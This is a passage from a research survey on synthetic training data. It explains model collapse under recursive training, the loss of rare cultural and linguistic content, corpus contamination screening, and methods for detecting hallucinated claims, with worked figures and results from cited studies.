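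Tang and Yen did not test cultural leanings. Liu and colleagues found little change in values in their mathematics experiments, but they didn't compare teachers with different cultural leanings. Their result shows that mathematics in general does not bring a model closer to a survey, but it leaves open whether a teacher's own leanings can pass to a student through mathematics.

The effect may be smaller for culture. Tang and Yen gave their teachers opposite dispositions, whereas ordinary teachers and students often share an American default, which leaves less to transfer. The effect was also fairly specific, since the students showed no consistent change in how often they complied with harmful requests.

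If cultural leanings pass on in this way, UPDESH's 7.3 million reasoning records would be an obvious place to look for them, because language models generated the English originals and another model translated them. Paraphrasing did not remove the signal, but translation might, and Tang and Yen did not test it.

A cultural version of the experiment would need two copies of one teacher, one trained to assume an American setting and the other an Indian one. Both would solve the same equations, with no names, currencies or places in the text. Students trained on their solutions would then be asked for an emergency phone number, without a country being named. If the two teachers' students gave different answers, filtering the equations for cultural content would not keep a teacher's assumptions from reaching its student.

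## What repeated training on generated text does to facts and cultures

The experiments described so far cover one round of training. The student model may then generate text to train another model, or its output may end up on the web, where developers collect training data. When this happens repeatedly, rare content disappears first, and text quality can decline later. Researchers call this process model collapse.

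### How a custom disappears

Suppose one in every 1,000 documents about Kerala describes a particular village's harvest custom, and a model has learned that proportion perfectly. If a developer has it write 1,000 documents, the chance that none of them mentions the custom is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

There is a 37% chance that none of those documents mentions the custom. If so, a model trained only on them can't pass the custom on, and neither can any later model trained the same way. Otherwise, the custom may appear in one document or in three, and the next model learns that accidental proportion. Repeating the calculation gives a 53% chance that the custom is gone after two rounds and 84% after ten.

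A custom is much more likely to survive in a larger sample. In a million generated documents, the same custom would appear about 1,000 times and almost certainly survive, but a custom found in one document in a million would again have a 37% chance of disappearing. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that forgetting takes a long time in simple cases with many samples.

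Besides finite sampling, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two other sources of loss, which are limits on what a model can represent and errors in how it learns. These errors accumulate because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes and adds its own.

The settings that developers use to generate text can speed up the loss. Suppose the choice between the village custom and a much better-known one comes down to a single word, with probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.8, which makes the most probable words even more likely, cuts the chance of the rare custom from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,600. Another common setting, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%. The model would then never mention the custom, even though it had learned about it.

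### Training only on generated text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) made model collapse widely known. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) describes the simplest example of collapse, in which someone fits a bell curve to real data, draws a sample from the curve, fits a new curve to that sample, and repeats the process. The spread of the curve almost certainly shrinks to zero, while its centre drifts away from the true value.

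Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, worked out what happens in a simple language model. It estimates the probability of each token in a given context from the token's share of n training examples. Each new model trains only on n examples from the previous one. Let D be the chance that two tokens drawn from a model differ. After m generations, its expected value is

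D_m = D_0 × (1 − 1/n)^m

Drawing twice from the new model amounts to picking two of its n training examples. With probability 1/n, both picks are the same example, so the tokens match. Otherwise, the two examples are independent draws from the previous model. Diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation, until the model always produces the same token in that context. Seddik and colleagues prove that this takes, on average, at least order n generations and at most order n², and their simulations suggest that it is closer to n.

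The same formula applies if each document counts as one draw. With 1,000 documents, diversity falls by only 1% in ten generations, but the village custom has an 84% chance of being lost by then. An overall measure of diversity can therefore stay high long after much of the rare content has disappeared.

The chance that a token is the last one left after repeated training on generated text equals its original probability, so a real custom is no more likely to remain than an invented one that was equally common at the start. If nine documents in 1,000 described the invented brass key and one described a real custom, the key would be nine times as likely to be the last one left.

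### Keeping real data

Seddik and colleagues describe training only on the previous model's output as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. They also studied training sets that keep the same N real examples in every generation and add n examples from the latest model. The expected distance from the first model then stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of generations.

Retaining real documents protects rare content. With 1,000 real documents and 1,000 generated ones, a custom found in one real document appears in at least one in 2,000 documents overall. If the same 1,000 real documents are mixed with 99,000 generated ones, that minimum falls to one in 100,000. Keeping real data also can't help a custom that was missing from it.

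Seddik and colleagues recommend using far less synthetic data than real data. They prove that the model stays within a chosen distance of the first one if the amount of synthetic data grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of real data. Exceeding that limit removes the guarantee but does not mean that collapse will follow. They also show that, with plenty of real data, diversity stays close to its original level even when synthetic examples far outnumber real ones.

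Shumailov and colleagues had first described model collapse in a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the best-known reply to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and the error stayed bounded. He and colleagues compare four arrangements:

| What each new model trains on | Result |
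|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | The model collapses |
| The original real data and all synthetic data so far | Error stays bounded |
| The original real data and the latest model's output | The model avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small |
| Newly collected real data and the latest model's output | Some synthetic data can help, but too much does harm |

In the first three arrangements, all the synthetic text ultimately comes from one batch of real data, so it can't contain more information than that batch. He and colleagues studied the fourth and found that pooling real and synthetic data without weighting them is never the best choice. When each round has equal amounts of both, the best weight for the real data is about 62%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. They derived this for standard statistical models, so it can't be applied directly to training a language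 model.

In *SIGMA* (2026), the output's variety shrank about ten times as much when each generation of the model started from the previous generation's weights as when every generation started from the same base model.

### What the two sides still dispute

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, who object that researchers use "model collapse" for several different things. The term can mean that a model becomes unable to fit real data at all, loses rare content, or gains less from each additional document. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most dramatic failures often come from unrealistic experiments that replace all the real data, and that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing a problem. They still accept that rare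 real content will disappear and that the harm often falls on particular groups.

However, Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Dohmatob and colleagues in which, at sufficient scale, larger datasets stopped bringing the usual improvement when only about 1% of the data was synthetic. This can happen even if error stays bounded, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

The August 2026 review by Xie and Hu does not resolve the dispute. It describes collapse as generally irreversible and recommends keeping real data in every round, but it cites neither Gerstgrasser and colleagues' reply nor Schaeffer and colleagues' critique. It also suggests limits on the share of synthetic data, such as 10% for medical, legal and financial tasks and 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, but cites no experiments to support them.

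The two sides disagree less about whether rare customs survive than their argument suggests. The bounded error is an average over all text, so it can stay low even when a model can no longer describe a custom that few documents mention.

### How facts change over generations

Rare facts can disappear just as rare customs do, and a model may replace them with something false. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) measured this with two models of about one billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They divided human-written text into equal parts and trained each model on the first. At each later stage, the model regenerated all its earlier training text, and the researchers added a new human-written part. By the sixth stage, about a sixth of the text was human-written, and the first part had been regenerated five times.

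To test recall, the researchers gave the model a passage from the training text with a true and a false continuation, and counted the answer as correct if the model gave the true one a higher probability. The grammar test similarly compared a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50% on both tests.

| Model and training text | Grammar, first and last stage | Recall of the first part, first and last stage |
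|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wikipedia articles | 75.1% → 63.3% | 80.3% → 64.3% |
| Gemma, Wikipedia articles | 71.2% → 61.2% | 78.5% → 65.2% |
| Llama, mixed text | 76.3% → 72.1% | 82.8% → 66.0% |
| Gemma, mixed text | 73.1% → 71.0% | 82.4% → 68.2% |

With the mixed text, which combined Wikipedia articles with everyday reasoning and school mathematics, recall fell by 14 to 17 points and grammar by only 2 to 4. This fits the common claim that models lose facts before they lose fluency. With Wikipedia articles alone, grammar fell by 10 to 12 points, nearly as much as recall.

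Llama's recall across all parts of the Wikipedia text rose from 64.0% to 69.2% even as it forgot the first part, because it was still learning from the new parts. A score for the whole dataset alone would not have shown the loss.

Some of the forgetting may not be caused by synthetic text. Each stage continued from the previous model's weights, and training on new facts can make a model forget old ones even when every fact is true. The experiment compares different training methods, so it can't show how much the model would have forgotten if the first part had stayed human-written.

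Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues also followed one passage through all six stages. The original describes the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling, including an author's claim to have won $1.25 million from him at golf and a television interview in which Jordan admitted to reckless decisions. In the first generated version, the golf becomes "sports bets" and the FBI replaces the interviewer from *60 Minutes*. The second version repeats these errors exactly. In the third, Jordan denies wrongdoing and cooperates with an investigation. The fourth adds an invented quotation in which Jordan claims never to have gambled, contradicting the original. In the fifth, the National Basketball Association fines Jordan $50,000, although it never fined him over gambling. In the sixth, the $1.25 million becomes a garbled figure that starts with $1 billion.

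The inventions form a story about a scandal, so each new one seems plausible given the one before. The prose is less convincing, since even the first version contains a broken sentence and the final one is hard to follow. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which output stayed grammatical and confident long after its accuracy had begun to fall. The Jordan passage is not a clear example of that, but larger models would probably make the same kind of errors in better sentences.

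Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues slowed the decline by changing the training loss. They had noticed that a fine-tuned model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself, so they ignored every token to which the model already gave a probability above 90%:

loss = −log p if p ≤ 0.9, and 0 if p > 0.9

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Llama's final recall of the first part of the Wikipedia text was 68.2% with the method and 64.3% without it. The method preserves a little more of what the model learned, but it cannot distinguish an unexpected token that belongs to a rare fact from one that belongs to an error.

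### Which parts of a language go first

Researchers have measured the loss of grammar more carefully than the loss of customs. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on generated text for ten generations. In each generation, the model wrote 50,000 passages (temperature 0.8, nucleus sampling at 95%), and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and the relation between a form's frequency and its loss closely matched how people make language more regular in experiments. Word forms also became more regular in English, German and Turkish.

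One measure improved before it got worse. Guo and colleagues scored how consistently English sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 over the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who checked only the early generations could conclude that the model was benefiting from its own text.

Filtering helped when it selected for meaning. In one condition, a larger model tested whether it could answer questions about each passage and summarise it faithfully, and whether the passage was consistent. The researchers kept the best 70%, which sustained the regular structure, while keeping a random 70% did not. Invented cultural details could still get through this filter, for example in a clear and consistent passage about a festival that does not exist.

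Losing a rare form can also remove something that speakers need. The position paper *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments on machine translation from English to French. The systems overused the masculine *président*, and after repeated training the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished. A model without that word can't produce the usual French word for a group of female presidents, but its output might still score well on average.

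### Whether small languages lose first

Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will affect low-resource communities first and most severely. Their languages and viewpoints are already rare in training data, and generated text can more easily outnumber what they have written. If a developer adds 90,000 generated documents to a language with 10,000 human-written ones, 90% of the collection is synthetic. Adding the same number to a billion English documents would barely change the collection's makeup.

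Jarvis and colleagues also expect the synthetic share to grow faster in these languages, because generating text is getting cheaper much faster than communities are gaining the means to publish their own. Without generated text, though, these languages may hardly appear in the training data. *BhashaKritika* describes a very large amount of text already generated for Indian languages.

More human text would help, but these communities are the least able to supply it. In a theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues use, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data when all the data are real, and a hundred times as much when 10% are synthetic. They acknowledge that their theoretical model may be too pessimistic.

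Most of this argument is prediction. The paper's only new measurement uses GPT-2, an old model trained mainly on English. Jarvis and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 predicted sentences in several languages. When they added sentences that GPT-2 had generated, every language became more predictable and the differences between languages shrank, which suggests that the text was becoming more alike. The largest changes were in Swedish and Polish, which are not the languages with the least digital text. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it does not show that a model lost any word or custom.

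They also give reasons the prediction might fail. If every language had the same share of synthetic text, languages with more data might be affected first. Users usually tell a model which language to write in, so a small language would not simply drop out of the output the way a rare word might. Vanmassenhove likewise assumes, without measuring it, that the effects will be worse for minority languages.

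Machine-written text is already common in many languages, and this is the best-supported part of the case. Vanmassenhove cites research finding that machine translation makes up a substantial portion of multilingual web content. Small editions of Wikipedia could bring such text into training data, because pipelines such as UPDESH use Wikipedia pages as source documents. If someone filled a small edition with unchecked translations, a teacher model would repeat their errors. A later model that learned the language from that text might then produce the next set of translations.

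For such a language, the usual advice to keep the real data assumes that somebody can still tell which articles people wrote.

### Screening a corpus before training

Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to estimate how contaminated a collection of text is without knowing where any of it came from. They calculate three features:

- The variety of the vocabulary, which tends to be lower in generated text.
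- The frequency of rare word sequences, which generated text tends to underuse.
- The disagreement between three small language models about how predictable each document is. Models tend to disagree less about generated text.

SynthSentry then compares the features with those of a sample that people wrote before language models were common:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The vector f contains the collection's three features, and μ contains their averages in the human sample. Σ records how much the features vary in that sample and how much they vary together, so two features that measure nearly the same thing don't count twice. A high score means the collection differs from ordinary human text, and a threshold determines which collections to flag.

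When Myakala and colleagues set the threshold directly from 15 human documents, aiming for 5% false alarms, they wrongly flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. Using a separate set of 100 documents lowered the rate to 4–7% in every subject. However, all of these "human" test documents except the computer code came from templates, so real contracts or medical notes could give different results.

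The evidence that the score detects contamination is also thin. In the main test, its rank correlation with the share of repetitive, hand-written filler was 0.93, but vocabulary alone reached 0.97. Myakala and colleagues expect the other two features to matter more for fluent text. In a small test with text from four language models, the score usually ranked generated documents above human ones, but each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind. They did not test text that had gone through several generations, so SynthSentry may detect machine writing in general without measuring how far collapse has progressed.

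Removing suspicious text can also do harm. The researchers hid eight invented facts in a mostly synthetic collection and trained a small model on what remained after different amounts of pruning. The model learned nearly all the facts without any pruning, so there was no damage for SynthSentry to repair. Removing 75% of the collection deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and the model then recalled only five or six of the eight.

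All the tests were in English. To use SynthSentry in a small language, a developer would need a sample of older human text and scoring models that work in that language, and both may be hard to find. SynthSentry could also flag unusual human writing as synthetic, and in a small collection, a deleted document might be the only one that describes a particular custom.

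## Detecting fabricated content in generated data

Developers who generate synthetic text need to find out which of its statements are false. They can look for outside evidence, compare several answers from the same model, examine a model's activations, or train a classifier on examples of errors. SynthSentry instead estimates how much of a collection came from language models, which these developers already know.

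### Checking claims against evidence

A claim checker splits a text into atomic claims, searches for evidence on each one, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. Given the invented reply about Onam, it would extract the claim that Kerala became a state in 1950, find a page that gives the year as 1956, and reject the claim.

The method goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes how later systems changed the first step, claim extraction, because FActScore's version works only for biographies. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects. It rewrites claims that contain vague references, so that "the festival" becomes "Onam", and drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question. According to the VeriScore paper (2024), this filtering also removes many claims worth checking. VeriScore instead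 extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, using the neighbouring sentences as context.

More recent systems try to check claims more efficiently, and *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises two of them. VeriFastScore is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to extract and verify all of a text's claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips the search when the model is already confident about a claim. It also uses longer passages from web pages, because search snippets often leave out the evidence.

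*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to manage the whole process. The model lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives its verdicts from memory. Otherwise it searches, summarizes the evidence in a short note, and uses the note to check every claim in the group. The models learned this from 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the correct verdicts.

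Zheng and colleagues compared their system with earlier ones on FaStFact-Bench, a set of 6,954 human-labelled claims. An F1 score is high only if a detector catches most errors and most of its flags are right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The search counts are averages over this test and one other.

| Checker | Searches per response | Macro-F1, out of 100 | Unsupported claims accepted |
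|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE, which searches until it can decide | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

Even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The real share missed is probably higher, because the scores cover only claims that the checker extracted in a form close to a labelled one, so false claims it never extracted don't count against it. This matters most for FActScore, whose F1 score for extraction was only 31, compared with 74 for EAVer.

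Searching for evidence does not always make verdicts more accurate. The earlier pipelines all ran on GPT-4.1 but had a lower macro-F1 than GPT-4.1 without search. On the second test, which uses VeriFastScore's own data, the order was reversed. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models judge claims less accurately as the supplied text gets longer, and that their accuracy also depends on where the evidence appears in it.

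A search can also return relevant pages that are easy to misread. EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it was highly confident about and 80% of those it had low confidence in, but for only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can pick the wrong year. Claims about obscure names lead to narrower searches with clearer results.

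Sometimes there is no evidence for or against a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks an encyclopedia that a language model wrote from memory, separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. EAVer has only two labels, supported and unsupported. A lack of evidence is a fair sign that a claim about a famous subject is invented, but it means very little for a claim about a village custom. A search for the brass key that floats down the river would find nothing, but so would a search for a real custom that nobody has described online. A developer who discards every unsupported claim will therefore discard some real local knowledge too.

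### Comparing a model's answers

Consistency checks need no outside evidence. They rely on the fact that a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer when asked again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call a wrong answer that depends on chance in this way a "confabulation", and use semantic entropy to detect it.

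They put the same question to a model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Another model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

Here x is the question, c is a group of answers, and the sum runs over every group. P(c | x) is the probability that the model gives an answer from group c. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

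Suppose a developer asks a teacher model ten times when Kerala became a state. If six answers say 1956, three say 1950 and one says 1947, the entropy of the answers is about 0.90, using natural logarithms. Ten different years would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, and ten identical years would give zero. The score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, so it doesn't depend on which answer ended up in the dataset. A record that says 1956, the correct year, would get the same score as one that says 1950, so a filter based on entropy would remove both or neither.

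To check longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split each of 21 biographies by GPT-4 into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to every question, and averaged the entropy over all the questions about a claim. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one published example, some answers gave the exact date on which a television service launched and others gave only the year, so the method treated a consistent model as uncertain. Grouping could be harder still in a language such as Odia, because it takes a model that can reliably tell whether two Odia sentences mean the same thing.

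The usual measure of accuracy for these methods is AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of question sets and models (versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral), semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691.

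The method is no more accurate on somewhat newer models of similar size. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) tested it on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with three sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.657 to 0.778.

### Errors that a model repeats

In about 12% of its hallucinations on one of these sets, Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples. The entropy is then zero, just as it is for a fact the model has learned perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover these cases. A model that has learned a false statement from its training data will repeat it, and the study of "delusions" by Xu and colleagues showed that repeated identical errors in that data make a student model more confident.

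Li, Dai and Li tried to make the errors less uniform by fine-tuning the models to word their answers in more varied ways. On trivia questions, this raised AUROC for Qwen from 0.732 to as much as 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.803. For Llama, ordinary fine-tuning didn't help, and the varied wording raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816. Different wording should not change a model's answer when the model has firmly learned a falsehood.

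False claims that follow other false claims are also harder to catch. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28–34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, and the later claims were nearly four times as numerous. Once the first error is in the text, the model treats it as given, and its uncertainty about the next word halves within a single token. The published comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how many of the later ones had entropy as low as that of true claims.

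Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a test for errors that a model repeats with confidence, which they call stubborn hallucinations. They suppose that a model learns a real fact from many different contexts and a stubborn error from a few odd ones, so the error should depend on more delicate settings of the model's parameters. To test an answer, they add a little random noise to the model's internal representation of the question. They then compare the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training on that answer would make to the model's last layer, with and without the noise:

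S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

Here g is the gradient without the noise, g′ is the gradient with it, and cos measures how closely their directions agree. A high S suggests an error. Liew and colleagues report that the score beats entropy-based methods on several benchmarks. Computing it requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used with closed teacher models.

Their assumption also fits poorly with some of the text that developers most want to check. The test could accept a misconception as fact because thousands of web pages repeat it in many contexts, and it might well flag a true account of a harvest custom because the account appears in only one document and so has a single context.

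### Reading a model's activations

A probe works on the activations that a model produces as it reads or writes a text. The developer needs a set of responses already labelled true or false. The model reads each one, the developer saves the activations at its last token, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two sets:

p = σ(w · h + k)

The activations h are a list of about 4,000 numbers in the models tested, w is the weights the classifier learns, k is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Once the classifier is trained, checking a new response takes one pass through the model, which uses far fewer resources than generating ten new answers or searching the web.

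Azaria and Mitchell introduced probes of this kind in 2023, and other researchers later built much more elaborate ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found little reason for the added complexity. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on two dialogue datasets, HaluEval and FaithDial. A plain linear classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.952. Replacing it with a small neural network changed the result by at most 0.002, and none of twelve more complicated designs did better.

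The activations for false responses have a different average from those for true ones, and Lee and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean shift:

δ = μ_false − μ_true

Measuring only how far a response lies along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. Most of the remaining gain came from accounting for how the thousands of activations vary together. Removing the direction δ from the data reduced detection to 0.499, no better than chance. This is limited evidence that the signal is simple, because a linear classifier can barely separate two groups that have the same average. The neural network did not improve on the linear classifier, which is better evidence.

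The direction changes from one dataset to another. The cosine between the directions for different datasets was only about 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A probe trained to detect false statements in dialogues may therefore be of little use on medical notes without labeled medical notes to train on.

A bigger problem for synthetic text is that the models in the main experiments only read true and false responses supplied by the datasets. Lee and colleagues also ran a small pilot on 817 answers that Qwen2.5 7B wrote itself. The direction learned from the supplied responses had worked well on those responses, but it scored 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than chance. The 0.952 therefore doesn't show how well such a probe would filter generated data. A probe can still work if its training examples resemble the text it has to check, though someone has to label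 those examples first. The probe in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* did improve training data that the models had written themselves.

### Learning from injected errors

Human-labelled errors are expensive, so many researchers have a language model insert false details into good text instead. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write two versions of each chatbot reply, one faithful to the source and one not. Each rewritten reply cost less than a cent, compared with 20 cents for a human label. They then fine-tuned T5-base, a model with only 223 million parameters, to tell the two versions apart.

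On 312 real chatbot replies that people had labelled, this detector had a macro-F1 of 76.2. The same small model scored 70.2 and 62.5 when trained on two earlier sets of injected errors, and prompting GPT-4 to judge the replies scored 60.8. On a harder test with three categories, this detector scored 47.3, only slightly ahead of the best earlier detector.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the injected errors resembled natural ones, by sorting samples of both into six types. The chatbot's own errors most often gave a real person or thing an attribute that the source didn't mention. Adding an entirely new name was rare, but the earlier sets of injected errors relied on it heavily:

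| Source of the errors | Errors that add a new entity | Divergence from the chatbot's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot itself | 5.0% | – |
| GPT-4's rewrites | 16.0% | 0.34 |
| HaluEval | 37.0% | 0.67 |
| FADE | 67.5% | 1.53 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. GPT-4's rewrites come closest to the chatbot's errors, but about 31% of the chatbot's errors fitted none of the named types, compared with 5% of the injected ones. A model asked to insert an error tends to make a recognisable one. The "faithful" versions were also unreliable. When people read a sample of 100, they found only 51 faithful, so about half of the detector's examples of good text contained errors. It is surprising that the detector worked as well as it did.

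If injected false responses are longer than true ones, or have a different tone, a detector trained on them can learn to recognise length or tone instead of falsehood. To avoid this problem, which they describe in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had language models describe the style of the good responses and then write false responses in that style. A judge model picked the most plausible of several candidates.

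Their detectors reached an average F1 of 93.8, but the test errors came from the same generators as the training errors. Two of the three error types were nonsensical replies and irrelevant content, and neither covers a factual error such as a wrong year for Kerala's statehood. Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 76.2 on real replies, which is a better indication of how well such a detector can perform.

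Detectors also have to keep up with the models they check, because a detector tuned on an old model's mistakes could easily miss a new one's. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector that prompted GPT-3.5 on four collections of errors. Its F1 was 78.0 on output from systems of 2020 and only 13.0 on a collection from late 2023 that included GPT-4's output. The collections differ in other respects, and F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, so the change in models may not explain the whole drop. Recent trained detectors rely less on how a false sentence sounds. Two fine-tuned models, VeriFastScore and EAVer, can compare a claim with evidence.

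### Detection in other languages

Nearly all of these results are for English. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested detection in four South African languages using text from the government's website, which is available in English and each of the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted matching facts from both versions of a page, then changed the same detail in each. For example, it replaced the Department of Home Affairs with the Department of Social Development as the office that issues identity documents. Native speakers checked a sample of the results. Each language has 3,500 statements, half of them false.

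Four open models judged each statement without any evidence. The table gives their F1 scores:

| Model | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 59.2 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 51.2 |

The models mostly erred by accepting false statements. In Sepedi, they missed 21.7% of the errors they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only 4.7% of the true statements they had accepted in English. Zheng and colleagues found the same bias in English, where Qwen3 8B accepted about 90% of unsupported claims before they trained it to search. Models seem to answer "true" when they can't distinguish true statements from false ones, which happens more often in Sepedi. For a developer, accepting false statements is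 worse than rejecting true ones, because the filtered data will look clean but still contain errors.

Changed numbers were the easiest errors to detect. In the four South African languages, Gemma's average F1 was 83.1 for numbers and 68.3 for the names of people and organisations. The models did much better when given up to five relevant facts before each judgement. Gemma's score rose from 71.3 to 85.5 in Sepedi and from 86.4 to 91.4 in English. Ralethe and Buys describe these results as an upper limit, because a real search would often return the wrong facts or none.

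All the errors were inserted deliberately by changing one detail each, and the models are small and no longer recent, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would detect its own mistakes in isiZulu. The gap between languages is more reliable evidence, because each model judged the same facts with the same changes in each language.

A competition at SemEval 2025, a series of shared tests for language technology, set teams a more precise task, which was to mark the exact words that were hallucinated in model answers across 14 languages. The score is the number of characters marked by both the system and the human annotators, divided by the number marked by either. If the annotators mark "1950" in a sentence about Kerala and a system marks "in 1950", they share four characters out of seven, so the system scores only 0.57 even though it found the error.

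Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe the entry from a team at Airbus, which covered four of the languages:

| Method | English | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no evidence | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Wikipedia | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on injected errors, with Wikipedia | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

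The Spanish score of 0.53 ranked first. Evidence improved every method in every language, although the team searched only the English Wikipedia and translated the other questions into English first. The search worked less well for the translated questions, partly because some relevant articles don't exist in English. That would be a far greater problem for questions about a small town in Odisha. The fine-tuned Llama matched the much larger Gemini on average, which suggests that injected errors are useful training data when the detector also has evidence.

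### What a filter leaves behind

To see what these accuracy figures mean for a dataset, suppose a teacher model has written 100,000 claims, of which 10% are false. A detector catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. If the developer deletes everything it flags, the result is:

| | False claims | True claims | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
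| Deleted | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| Left | 2,000 | 81,000 | 2.4% |

The filter removes most of the falsehoods, but more than half of what it deletes is true. In general, if a share r of the claims is false, and the detector catches a share c of the false claims and wrongly flags a share m of the true ones, then

false share left = r(1 − c) / [r(1 − c) + (1 − r)(1 − m)]

The result depends heavily on the initial error rate. If only 2% of the claims are false, the same detector deletes 1,600 false claims and 9,800 true ones, or about six true claims for every false one. In a smaller language, a quarter of the claims might be false and the detector might catch only 60% of them. About 13% of the remaining claims would then be false, a higher share than in the unfiltered text in the first example.

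A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of true claims is better than most of the detectors described here. EAVer caught 64% of the unsupported claims on FaStFact-Bench. If a detector caught 64% of errors and still wrongly flagged 10% of true claims, 4.2% of the claims left after removing the flagged ones would be false.

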